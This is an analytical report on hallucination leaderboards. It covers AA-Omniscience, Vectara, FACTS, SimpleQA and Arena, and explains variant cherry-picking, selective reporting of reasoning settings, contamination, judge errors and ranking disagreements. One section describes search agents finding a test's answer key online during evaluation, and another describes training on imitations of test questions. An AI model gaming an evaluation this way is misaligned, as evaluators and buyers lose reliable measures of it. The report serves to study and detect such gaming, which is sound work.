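Choosing the highest-scoring of several equally reliable versions can raise a model's AA-Omniscience score only slightly. For a model that gets 63% of the 3,000 questions right and 19% wrong, chance alone gives the net score a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 points. The best of ten such versions would then score up to 2.2 points too high on average, and the best of 27 up to 2.9. The real gain is probably smaller, because models answer many questions the same way every time.

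A two-point gain could still have decided first place in September 2026, when the top three results were within a point of each other. It couldn't explain Gemini 4 Carbon's later six-point lead. If the versions really differ, for example in how often they abstain, a developer can gain more by choosing the one that best fits the scoring rule.

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where users compare two anonymous replies and vote for the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that a few developers could test many private versions and publish only the results they liked. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the company released Llama 4. The platform's operators disputed parts of the paper.

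Singh and colleagues also submitted identical copies of a model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one copy ranked several places above the other. The difference was within the margin of error, but Arena doesn't give tied ranks.

In a more serious case, Meta advertised a second-place Arena result for Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, using an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version came about 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. Chance could not plausibly produce a 30-place gap, so most of it must have come from the tuning.

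Only part of this applies to hallucination tests. Friendly, detailed replies can win votes, but style doesn't make a wrong answer correct on a closed-book test. Grounded tests that use judge models are more vulnerable, since the judge's scores may also depend on style.

A developer can raise its score by choosing the best-scoring version of a model on any test whose results it sees before publication. It is unknown whether any developer has used Artificial Analysis's private testing, or the published AA-Omniscience questions, to choose between versions. The Llama 4 case gives buyers a reason to check that the version being sold is the one that earned the advertised score.

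### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues at MIT studied a related strategy in which a developer openly enters several copies of the same model. They proved that this can benefit the developer even if every voter is honest and Arena's statistical model is correct. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, so each is another chance at a high score. Adding copies also changes the competition that every other model faces, which can help or hurt the developer, but this effect is small when there are many votes. Copies are most useful to a developer whose model could win but isn't certain to.

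Arena is vulnerable because its leading models have similar scores. Hays and colleagues note that the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, and that a typical pair of models had tens to hundreds of votes. If two identical models were compared in 100 votes, one would win by at least 58 to 42 about 13% of the time. Arena combines thousands of votes for each model, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

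A proposed correction, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict the developer's order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two copies, A and B, and ranks A first. If A scores 1,400 and B scores 1,420, both get 1,400. If A scores 1,420 and B scores 1,400, both keep their scores. The developer's best score is always the one A earned, so entering B can't raise it.

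Hays and colleagues prove that this rule limits how much a developer can gain from extra copies, and that the limit halves when the number of votes quadruples. In simulations based on Arena data, the rule also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers ranked their own models imperfectly.

A hallucination ranking could apply the same rule to one model's reasoning settings. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at "xhigh", which allows more reasoning. If OpenAI had ranked xhigh first, both would have received 43, and Astra would have tied with Claude Fable 5.1 instead of leading.

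The rule wouldn't have prevented the Llama 4 episode, because it covers only models that a developer enters publicly. A developer could still test 27 versions in private and enter one. Singh and colleagues proposed limiting the number of private versions and barring developers from withdrawing scores, which would address that problem more directly.

### Reporting a setting that few customers use

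Many models let customers choose how much they reason before answering. More reasoning can help a model catch a mistake or detect that it lacks the answer, but it costs more and takes longer. A developer can therefore advertise the score from its most expensive setting while most customers use a cheaper one.

Artificial Analysis tests models under conditions that favor thorough reasoning. It lets reasoning models use the maximum output length their developers allow, while it normally limits other models to 16,384 tokens. On its November board, the three highest accuracy scores all came from Claude models at the "max" or "xhigh" setting. A company that limits reasoning to save money may get lower accuracy.

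The published scores are not enough to determine how large the difference is. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% at max and 67% at xhigh, and Astra did slightly better with less reasoning. These are neighboring settings near the top of the range, so the gap between the highest and lowest settings could be much larger.

More reasoning may hurt scores on grounded tests. Vectara reported hallucination rates above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and other reasoning models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. These models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause. Testing one model at several reasoning settings would show whether it is.

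The clearest misleading claim is still xAI's, described earlier, that the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on the market. Artificial Analysis had listed the settings separately, so a careful buyer could have noticed that the reasoning versions held the record. Because the number of customers using each setting is unknown, nobody can say how far a headline score is from the typical customer's experience.

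### When publishers change the questions

If a developer has tuned a model to a particular test, the model should fall relative to other models when the publisher replaces the questions, so changes to the test set are natural experiments that can reveal tuning. Publishers make some of these changes partly to discourage tuning. In September 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its Intelligence Index to prevent gaming.

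Vectara made the largest change, replacing its 1,000 articles with the larger, harder set described earlier and rewriting the prompt. It introduced the new set partly to stop models from "overfitting" to a single style of evaluation. Hallucination rates rose, and Vectara reported that Gemini 3 Pro, at 13.6%, missed the top 25. The announcement didn't include the old scores, so it doesn't show which models' scores worsened most.

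Even a complete comparison of the old and new rankings would be hard to interpret. A model may summarize news stories well and 32,000-token manuals badly even if nobody tuned it to news stories. The old order was also partly due to chance, because the leading models had similar scores. A rate of 3.3% has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 articles and about 0.4 with the new set. Some models would therefore have changed places even if the new articles had been just like the old ones.

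Vectara could better separate these explanations by comparing old scores with new scores on only the 3,792 simpler articles. If a model fell sharply against its competitors on those articles, difficulty would be a less convincing explanation, though the new prompt could still be responsible.

AA-Omniscience v1.1 offers a second natural experiment. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 published questions, along with questions that no longer separated models because nearly every model answered them correctly. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones. The table compares the top three before the change, from Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, with the top three afterward, from Artificial Analysis.

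| Measure and place | September 2026, old questions | November 2026, v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score, 1st | GPT-6 Astra (high), 44 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 |
| Net score, 2nd | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 43 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 |
| Net score, 3rd | GPT-6 Astra (xhigh), 43 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Accuracy, 1st | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 67% | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% |
| Accuracy, 2nd | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 66% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% |
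| Accuracy, 3rd | Claude Fable 5 (max), 65% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |

The change in questions may not be why Astra lost its lead. Google had not yet released Carbon when Astra was first, so Carbon would have been a new competitor on either set of questions. Astra may not have lost any points, since a model could score as high as 45 on the new questions and still miss the top three.

Fable 5.1 is the only model in the top three for net score on both the old and new questions. It gained 3 points, although most models scored lower on the new questions. If Anthropic had tuned it to the old questions, its score would probably have fallen. The gain could also mean that the new or corrected questions happened to suit Fable.

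Removing saturated questions can't by itself change the order of the models. Suppose every model gets the same s questions right, and the publisher removes them. A model's net score changes from 100 × (c − w)/N to 100 × (c − w − s)/(N − s). Because s and N are the same for every model, whichever model was ahead stays ahead. The ranking by accuracy also stays the same. The hallucination rate doesn't change, because its denominator never included those questions.

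Removing saturated questions lowers scores, however. If they made up a tenth of the test, a net score of 43 would fall to about 37. Fable's rise must therefore come from the other changes or from chance. The same must be true of most of the fall in Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate from 15% to 4%.

Artificial Analysis could learn much more by scoring the retained and new questions separately. If one model's score fell more than its competitors' scores from the retained questions to the new ones, it would be reasonable to suspect tuning. All the models would face the same two groups of questions, so a general difference in difficulty between the groups would matter less. However, leaked questions would produce the same pattern, and so would new questions on subjects the model happened to know less about.

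## Have the test questions leaked into the models?

Some test questions have probably reached some models, but nobody has shown that this changed the order of a hallucination ranking. Contamination means test questions or answers reaching a model in training, or through search during the test. The best direct evidence on contamination comes from AA-Omniscience, where models do about equally well on public and private questions. However, the public questions were new when Artificial Analysis made that comparison, and the comparison would not detect other forms of contamination.

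### How questions reach a model

OpenAI put SimpleQA online with its answers in 2024, so any developer that has collected web pages since then may have collected the test too. Deleting exact copies from the training data only partly solves the problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions of the questions and synthetic data can remain and still indicate the right answers.

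A developer can also train on close imitations of a test's questions. For example, SimpleQA has 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a developer could teach a model the founding date of every municipality in the country. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this kind of targeting "benchmaxxing", and uses "benchleaking" only when a test's own questions enter the training data.

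If the model has a search tool, it may find the answer key online during the test.

Even unpublished questions aren't entirely private, because a publisher testing a commercial model normally sends every question to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. A developer that saved the questions could work out the answers later.

The company behind the judge model receives even more, because the grading prompt that Jackson and colleagues published includes the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply. Gemini models graded AA-Omniscience until August 2026, and an OpenAI model now does. OpenAI's GPT-5 also drafted and revised the original questions. Google's and OpenAI's models have therefore processed private questions together with their answers. There is no evidence that either company trained on this material, and contracts may forbid it, but outsiders can't check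 whether they did.

### Knowing the fact and knowing the question

Contamination is harder to define on a factual test than on a test of reasoning, because a model that learns an answer from a leaked copy of the test has still learned the fact. One question in SimpleQA Verified is which famous drummer opened a Wahoo's Fish Taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004. A model may answer "Travis Barker" because it learned the name from a news story, which is the kind of knowledge the test should measure, or because it learned the name from a copy of the test.

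A publisher asks a sample of 1,000 questions to estimate how a model would do on a vast number of similar ones. If a developer trains the model on those 1,000, it improves on them but hardly at all on the rest, so its score is no longer a good estimate.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, counts a question as contaminated only if the question itself is online in nearly the same words, not if a web page merely contains the fact. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to treat practice questions that imitate a test's. A model that has learned every founding date in Colombia does know more, but its SimpleQA score would overstate how much more. Practice questions could also teach a model to abstain when given AA-Omniscience's instructions without making it more careful with ordinary users.

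### What leak tests have found

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a leak only if the model then reproduced another question from the same test and its reference answer. The table shows the share of questions that leaked in six of the 20 tests.

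| Test | Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | Graduate-level science | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
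| TriviaQA | Short factual questions | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, even copied a typo from HumanEval. Its average score of 85.2 was the highest of the four models, but it fell to 68.6, the lowest, when the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions. Leaks can change which model ranks first, at least on other kinds of tests.

TriviaQA is the closest of the 20 tests to SimpleQA, so its very low reproduction rates are mildly reassuring. But the method detects only what a model writes out. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval but only 6% of HumanEval+, which uses the same programming problems with different reference solutions. A model can therefore be familiar with a test's questions and still have a low measured rate.

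No leak test published in 2026 seems to cover SimpleQA itself. *SimpleQA Verified* offers some indirect evidence about older models. In September 2025, almost a year after OpenAI published the questions and answers, the best model tested had an F1 score of only about 55 on both the original and the shorter set. That model can't have memorized nearly all of the answers, but it may have learned many of them from the test. The answers had been public for longer when newer models were trained.

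The Colombian questions would allow a better check. Colombia has about 1,100 municipalities, so a researcher could compare a model's accuracy on the 119 in SimpleQA with its accuracy on the others. A large gap would suggest that the model had learned from the test.

Other detection methods produce false alarms and miss some contamination. Many ask a model to complete a test question from its opening words. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models can complete text verbatim without having trained on it, and that a short period of reinforcement learning can hide earlier contamination.

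Two methods of detecting leaked questions can also give very different results on the same test. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a web search flagged 13.8% of a sample of MMLU questions as contaminated, while a method that asked six models to fill in hidden parts of the questions flagged 72.5%.

Rewording the questions can miss a leak, although a model that has memorized the original wording should do worse on a new version. *CleanScore* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 100 multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy rose by 49 points on those questions and by 51 points on reworded versions with the same answer options, so an auditor comparing the two would have found no sign of the leak. A reworded SimpleQA question would also keep its original answer, so the check could fail there for a similar reason.

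### Public and private questions on AA-Omniscience

Comparing scores on public and private questions can test for leaks without rewording any questions. Artificial Analysis did this in October 2026, when it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

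If many models had memorized public questions, they would have scored higher on them. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a net score of 46, and memorizing a random fifth of the public questions would have raised its score across all the public questions to about 57. The comparison rules out widespread gaps of that size. It is weaker evidence about any one model, because an 11-point gap for one of the 86 models would change the average by only 0.13 points. The company's chart plots the models individually, so readers can check it for outliers.

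There are also reasons to expect a close match. The public questions in v1.1 replaced the original 600 and had probably never been online before, so models built before October could hardly have learned them from the published set. For the first version, Jackson and colleagues also selected the public questions so that models' results on them would closely match those on the full test. If the company did so again, that selection explains some of the agreement.

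The comparison will be more useful as a baseline for judging future models. Developers can now train on the new public questions. If a future model does much better on those than on the private ones, contamination would be a likely explanation.

Even then, equal scores wouldn't rule out training on imitations of the questions, which should help about equally with both sets. They also wouldn't rule out leaks through developers' servers. Artificial Analysis had been sending the questions it kept from the first version to those servers for almost a year. Some of those questions are now public and others private, so a developer that had saved them would gain on both sets.

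### FACTS publishes about half its questions

Google's FACTS suite also has public and private questions, but a much larger share of them is public. Cheng and colleagues give these numbers for three of the four tests.

| Test | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | 1,052 | 1,052 |
| FACTS Search | 890 | 994 |
| FACTS Multimodal | 711 | 811 |

Memorizing public questions raises a model's score more when they make up a larger share of the test. Suppose a model answers 60% of FACTS Parametric correctly and then memorizes a random fifth of the public questions. Its accuracy would rise to 68% on the public half and 64% overall. If a tenth of AA-Omniscience's questions are public, as in the first version, memorizing a random fifth of those would raise Fable 5.1's overall net score by only about 1 point.

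Cheng and colleagues report only the average of the public and private results for each test. Kaggle, which runs the tests, could publish both results without revealing any private questions. For a model with an accuracy of around 60% on FACTS Parametric, a gap of more than about 4 points between the public and private results would be unlikely to arise by chance.

### Finding the answer key during the test

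A model with a search tool can look up leaked answers during a test, even if it hasn't memorized them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models, tested search agents on SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. On about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

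When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. That drop would lower a score on the whole test by less than half a point, but further experiments suggested that other websites were leaking answers too. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found a larger effect on six sets of medical questions, where leaks through search raised measured performance by up to 4%.

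Models with search tools get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified. That alone isn't evidence of cheating, because every question came from web pages that a search engine can legitimately find. Google therefore recommends the test only for models without tools.

This kind of leak can't affect closed-book tests such as AA-Omniscience and FACTS Parametric. FACTS Search is more exposed, because 890 of its questions are public. Filtering the search results to remove pages that contain the test questions would reduce the risk. HalluHard also tests models with web search, but it has no fixed answer key for them to find.

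### What Google found in SimpleQA

An important advantage of public questions is that other people can find the mistakes in them. Google's researchers could examine all 4,326 SimpleQA questions because OpenAI had published them. The table shows how the researchers reduced the set to 1,000.

| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
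| Remove questions with very similar meanings | 224 | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with very similar wording | 207 | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous or disputed questions without numerical answers | 101 | 1,117 |
| Remove disputed questions with numerical answers | 44 | 1,073 |
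| Remove easy questions | 73 | 1,000 |

Most of the 3,326 removals had nothing to do with wrong reference answers. The researchers removed 145 questions for ambiguity or conflicting sources, about 12% of the 1,218 that remained when they checked for these faults. The share in the original test was probably lower, because the researchers had earlier favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and models are especially likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is faulty.

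The researchers also corrected some answers and relaxed the grading of numbers. For example, SimpleQA's reference answer for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, and the old grader marked 2,111,532 as wrong. Adding acceptable ranges to such answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, so the old grader had counted some reasonable answers as hallucinations.

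Three models did significantly worse on the final set than on the original, with F1 scores 3.5 points lower for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. The way the researchers selected questions explains these drops better than the possibility that the models had learned the original test. The researchers chose hard questions using the errors of three models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Sonnet 4, and related models tend to miss similar questions.

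### The cost of keeping questions private

Outsiders couldn't do the same for a private set. Readers can't see how many faults Artificial Analysis corrected in AA-Omniscience's private questions for v1.1, or how many remain. Vectara's articles are all private, so nobody outside the company can check whether its detector was right about a particular summary.

Publishing a representative sample of a private test's questions lets outsiders estimate how many of its answers are wrong. If they checked 600 questions and found that 5% had wrong answers, the rate for the whole test would probably be between about 3% and 7%. They could then judge how much to trust a small difference between two models, but they still couldn't correct the private answers or tell which models' scores the errors had lowered.

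Publishers could also release private questions once they stop using them. AA-Omniscience went from 6,000 questions to 3,000, some of them new, so Artificial Analysis must have more than 2,400 old questions that it has never published and no longer needs. Releasing them would let outsiders check the answers with little risk to the current test, though any that closely resemble current questions would have to stay private. But nearly every model answered many of the retired questions correctly, so they probably contain fewer errors than the harder questions still in use.

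## Why do rankings disagree about which model is most reliable?

Rankings disagree mainly because they test different abilities. A model that answers "I don't know" to an obscure question may still add unsupported details to a summary. Rankings also disagree because of faulty grading, different settings or too few questions, which can change a model's rank by just as much.

### Models that change places

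In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-best net score, 26, on Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience leaderboard. On Vectara's ranking in May, it hallucinated in 12.0% of its summaries, the worst result among the 11 models compared by CodingFleet, a company that offers access to AI models. CodingFleet's copy of Vectara's figures is probably accurate, since its AA-Omniscience scores for the top models match the publisher's.

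The table compares Vectara's May results with AA-Omniscience results from March to May. The hallucination rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum. The commenter's figure for GPT-5.5 agrees with the other sources.

| Model | Vectara: summaries with a hallucination | AA-Omniscience: net score | AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% | – | 94% |
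| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | −4 | 26% |
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 2 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | 33 | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% | 6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 26 | 36% |

Six of these models have both a Vectara rate and a net score. The rank correlation between the two is −0.43, where 1 would mean both put the models in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. Six models are too few to show that the true relationship is negative, but the rankings are unlikely to agree closely.

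Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also changes places with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On HalluHard without web search, 74.8% of GLM-5.2's claims failed, compared with 46.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking. On AA-Omniscience, GLM-5.2 probably has the lower hallucination rate. The Hacker News commenter gives its rate as 28%, which is plausible for a model that attempts 47% of the questions and implies that about 26% of its responses are right and 21% wrong. CodingFleet lists GPT-5.4 with a net score of 5.7, which puts its hallucination rate above 28% unless it got fewer than about 26% of the questions right, and even the older GPT-5 got 39% right.

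GLM-4.7, an earlier Z.ai model, had a hallucination rate of 90% on AA-Omniscience, and 77.1% of its claims failed on HalluHard. GLM-5.2's rate was 62 points lower on AA-Omniscience but only about 2 points lower on HalluHard. The newer model declines many short questions it can't answer, but this caution hardly helped when it had to write a long answer with citations.

### Different abilities

Google's FACTS suite is the best place to see the effect of the task, because one publisher gave four tests to the same 15 models and scored all four by accuracy. The scores that Cheng and colleagues published give these rank correlations:

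| | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal (questions about images) | 0.54 | | |
| Parametric (closed-book) | 0.28 | 0.54 | |
| Search | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

With 15 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. A model's rank on the grounded test therefore predicts little about its rank on the closed-book test (Parametric), and almost nothing about its rank on the search test. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on Grounding and 13th on Search. OpenAI's o3 came 14th on Grounding and fourth on both Parametric and Search.

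The FACTS Score averages four tests, which hides differences between models on individual tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same score, 62.1 and 61.8, but Gemini is 7 points ahead on closed-book questions and 14 points behind on search.

The tests plausibly draw on different skills. A closed-book test depends on what the model has stored, while a search test also depends on choosing good queries and combining the results. Knowing more could lower a model's score on a grounded test, because the model has more outside facts to add and the judges count those as unsupported.

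Two grounded tests can also disagree. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on FACTS Grounding, within a point of second place, but missed the top 25 on Vectara's board with a hallucination rate of 13.6%. Only FACTS fails answers that give too little information, so fuller answers help a model on FACTS but increase its risk of hallucinating on Vectara's test.

Two closed-book tests can also rank the same models differently, even when both report accuracy. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% right and Grok 4 about 40%. On FACTS Parametric, Opus got 31% and Grok 59%. Abstention explains little of the gap on FACTS Parametric, because Opus got 36% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 64% for Grok.

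The subject matter may explain more. FACTS Parametric questions cover things many people look up, such as a rapper's hometown or a boxer's record, while AA-Omniscience questions cover professional subjects. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, models from three developers led its six subject areas, so the order varies by subject even within one test. The reasoning setting may also matter. The AA-Omniscience score is for Opus with extended reasoning, but Cheng and colleagues label Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "Thinking" and not Opus 4.5, so they may have tested Opus without it.

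### Different measures of the same answers

Two rankings can use the same questions and grades and still place two models in opposite order. Cheng and colleagues give the example of o3 and GPT-5 on FACTS Parametric. The net scores below follow from their other figures.

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| Abstained | 1.9% | 13.3% |
| Attempted accuracy | 58.2% | 64.3% |
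| F1 score | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Net score | 16 | 25 |

Accuracy is the only score on which o3 leads, and its 1.3-point lead is within the margin of error. GPT-5's six-point lead in attempted accuracy is too large to be due to chance. The two models may know about the same amount, in which case the main difference is that GPT-5 more often declines to answer when it would have been wrong.

GPT-5 mini's rank changes much more. It abstained on 68% of the questions, so it came 14th of 15 by overall accuracy, with 16%. By accuracy on attempted questions, it came seventh, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose overall accuracy was almost twice as high.

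The image test has a similar split, although abstention isn't the cause. Gemini 3 Pro was best at including the essential facts, and GPT-5 mini was best at avoiding contradictions. An answer must pass both checks, and the second is strict. In one example, a model's description of a mural by Kay Rosen covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was in white text inside the mural, when it is in black text below. That error would matter to a user cataloguing the work but might not matter to one who wanted a description for a website.

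The choice of measure matters much less if models rarely abstain. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework that generates new safety, security and privacy tests, includes a hallucination test on which 20 models abstained only 2.3% of the time on average. *SSP-Bench* ranks the models by the share of all responses that weren't hallucinations, and again by attempted accuracy. The reported correlation between the two rankings implies that only about 6 of the 190 pairs of models changed order.

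### Different instructions

AA-Omniscience's instruction to answer only when confident seems to affect some models more than others, which can change their order in the ranking. If it made every model more cautious by the same amount, it would change the scores more than the order. The table compares how often four models abstained on FACTS Parametric with the share of questions they left unanswered on AA-Omniscience.

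| Model | FACTS Parametric | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 6% |
| Grok 4 | 8% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 24% |

Grok 4 abstained less often than GPT-5 on FACTS but more often on AA-Omniscience. The instruction may explain the reversal, but the two benchmarks also use different questions. A publisher could separate the two causes by giving models the same questions with and without the instruction. Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment with stated scoring rules came close to this test.

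Small changes in wording can also affect results. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompts on eight tests, including TruthfulQA and the medical test Med-HALT, and found that results on individual questions often depended on the prompt. This happened across a wide range of model families.

Sensitivity to prompt wording is stronger evidence against trusting a single answer than against trusting a ranking. If a new prompt turns 100 right answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into right ones, the model's accuracy stays the same. The ranking changes only if the new wording helps some models more than others. Publishers usually run only one prompt, so readers can't tell how often a different wording would change the ranking.

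### Judges that apply different standards

Some grading disagreements come from what the judge is told to check. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that, on tests with short reference answers, a judge asked whether the reference supports an answer will label many factually correct answers as hallucinations. For example, if the reference answer for Albert Einstein's birthplace is "Ulm" and a model replies "Ulm, in the Kingdom of Württemberg", the reply is true, but the reference doesn't support the second half.

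These errors mostly go in one direction, so asking more questions won't average them out. They also penalize models that add detail more than models that give one-word answers. A more capable judge could make the same errors by following the instructions correctly.

Judges that follow the same standard still differ in how strictly they apply it. The table covers the 320 FACTS Grounding responses that people also rated, and its counts are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Cheng and colleagues report. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were judges in the first version of the test, and the current judges are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

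| Grader | Responses accepted | Bad responses caught, of 68 | Good responses failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 68 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 96% | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 77% | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 77% | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 64% | 46 | 69 |

The same responses would score 96% with one judge and 64% with another, so scores from different judges can't be compared. A judge's overall agreement with people can also mislead. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 81% of the time, more than any other judge in the test, mainly because it accepted nearly every response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted almost the same share of responses as people did but caught fewer than a third of the bad ones.

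Grading errors also shrink the differences between models' scores. On average, the two current judges accept about 78% of good responses and 42% of bad ones. If those rates held for every model, a model with 10 points more good responses than its competitor would score only about 4 points higher. A slight bias in the judges toward the competitor's style could then reverse the order.

The rates probably don't hold for every model. If they did, a model that wrote only bad responses would score about 42%, but o4-mini scored 29%. The 42% estimate is based on only 68 bad responses, so it could be off by about 10 points, but the gap is 13. Either the judges were harsher on o4-mini than on the validation responses, or they disqualified many of its answers for saying too little.

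The judge for the image test has similar weaknesses. When it reported a contradiction, people agreed 63% of the time, and it found 78% of the contradictions people had marked. Its macro-F1 was 72% for verdicts on essential facts and 78% for verdicts on contradictions.

Short factual answers are easier to grade. As described earlier, changing the judges made little difference to FACTS Parametric results or to most models' Intelligence Index scores. Artificial Analysis says it chose AA-Omniscience's current judge because its grades closely matched human ones. Judge errors are therefore a better explanation for disagreements between grounded tests than between closed-book ones.

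### Vectara's two graders

HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's main leaderboard, is a classifier rather than a language-model judge. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* argues that using one language model to judge another is slow and expensive, and can create an "echo chamber" when the two are similar. But Vectara's researchers later built a language-model judge, FaithJudge, for their second leaderboard, and they report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that it is substantially better than existing detectors.

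An outside result suggests that a detector can miss many hallucinations. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists a Vectara detector with 100% precision and 26.9% recall on a set of labeled answers. Every answer it flagged contained a hallucination, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the answers that had one. The listing doesn't give the detector's version, so the commercial version used for the leaderboard may do better.

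If the leaderboard's detector missed the same share, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's true rate would be about 12%, not 3.3%. The models would stay in the same order if the detector missed an equal share of each model's hallucinations. But a detector that catches 30% of one model's hallucinations and 20% of another's could reverse their order. If the first model hallucinates in 10% of its summaries and the second in 12%, the leaderboard would show 3.0% and 2.4%, ranking the worse model higher.

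FaithJudge grades a summary using examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other summaries of the same article. Its developers measure it by sensitivity (the share of hallucinated summaries it catches) and specificity (the share of sound ones it accepts). The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) notes that with ten examples, the prompt includes the human annotations for the summary being graded, so the result at that setting overstates how well FaithJudge would do on new summaries.

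OpenAI's o3-mini-high got very different results from the two graders. Its hallucination rate was 0.8% on Vectara's old board in August 2025, according to a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects. On the FaithJudge board, it was 12.5%, about 16 times as high and twice the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The judge is only part of the explanation, because the FaithJudge board also includes question answering and turning data into text. Vectara could isolate the judge's effect by running both judges on the same summaries and having people check the cases where the verdicts differ.

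### Reasoning, search and hosting

CodingFleet lists Opus 4.7 twice on AA-Omniscience, with a net score of 26.2 with adaptive reasoning and 14.2 for the plain entry, presumably without it. The lower score would have put it sixth on CodingFleet's list instead of second. CodingFleet doesn't say which setting produced Vectara's 12.0%, so the reversal may partly come from comparing the model with reasoning to the model without it. Using the lower net score changes the correlation from −0.43 to −0.14.

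CodingFleet also claims that reasoning raises hallucination rates on Vectara's board by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. Its evidence is weak because it compares different models, such as Grok 3 (5.8%) and Grok 4 Fast with reasoning (20.2%).

HalluHard compares results with and without web search more cleanly, because it uses the same questions and grading system for both. The figures are the shares of claims that failed in early 2026.

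| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a lower hallucination rate than Opus without search, but search reversed their order because it halved Opus's rate and cut GPT-5.2's by less than a third. Both rankings can be correct, and which one is useful to a company depends on whether the product it plans to use has search.

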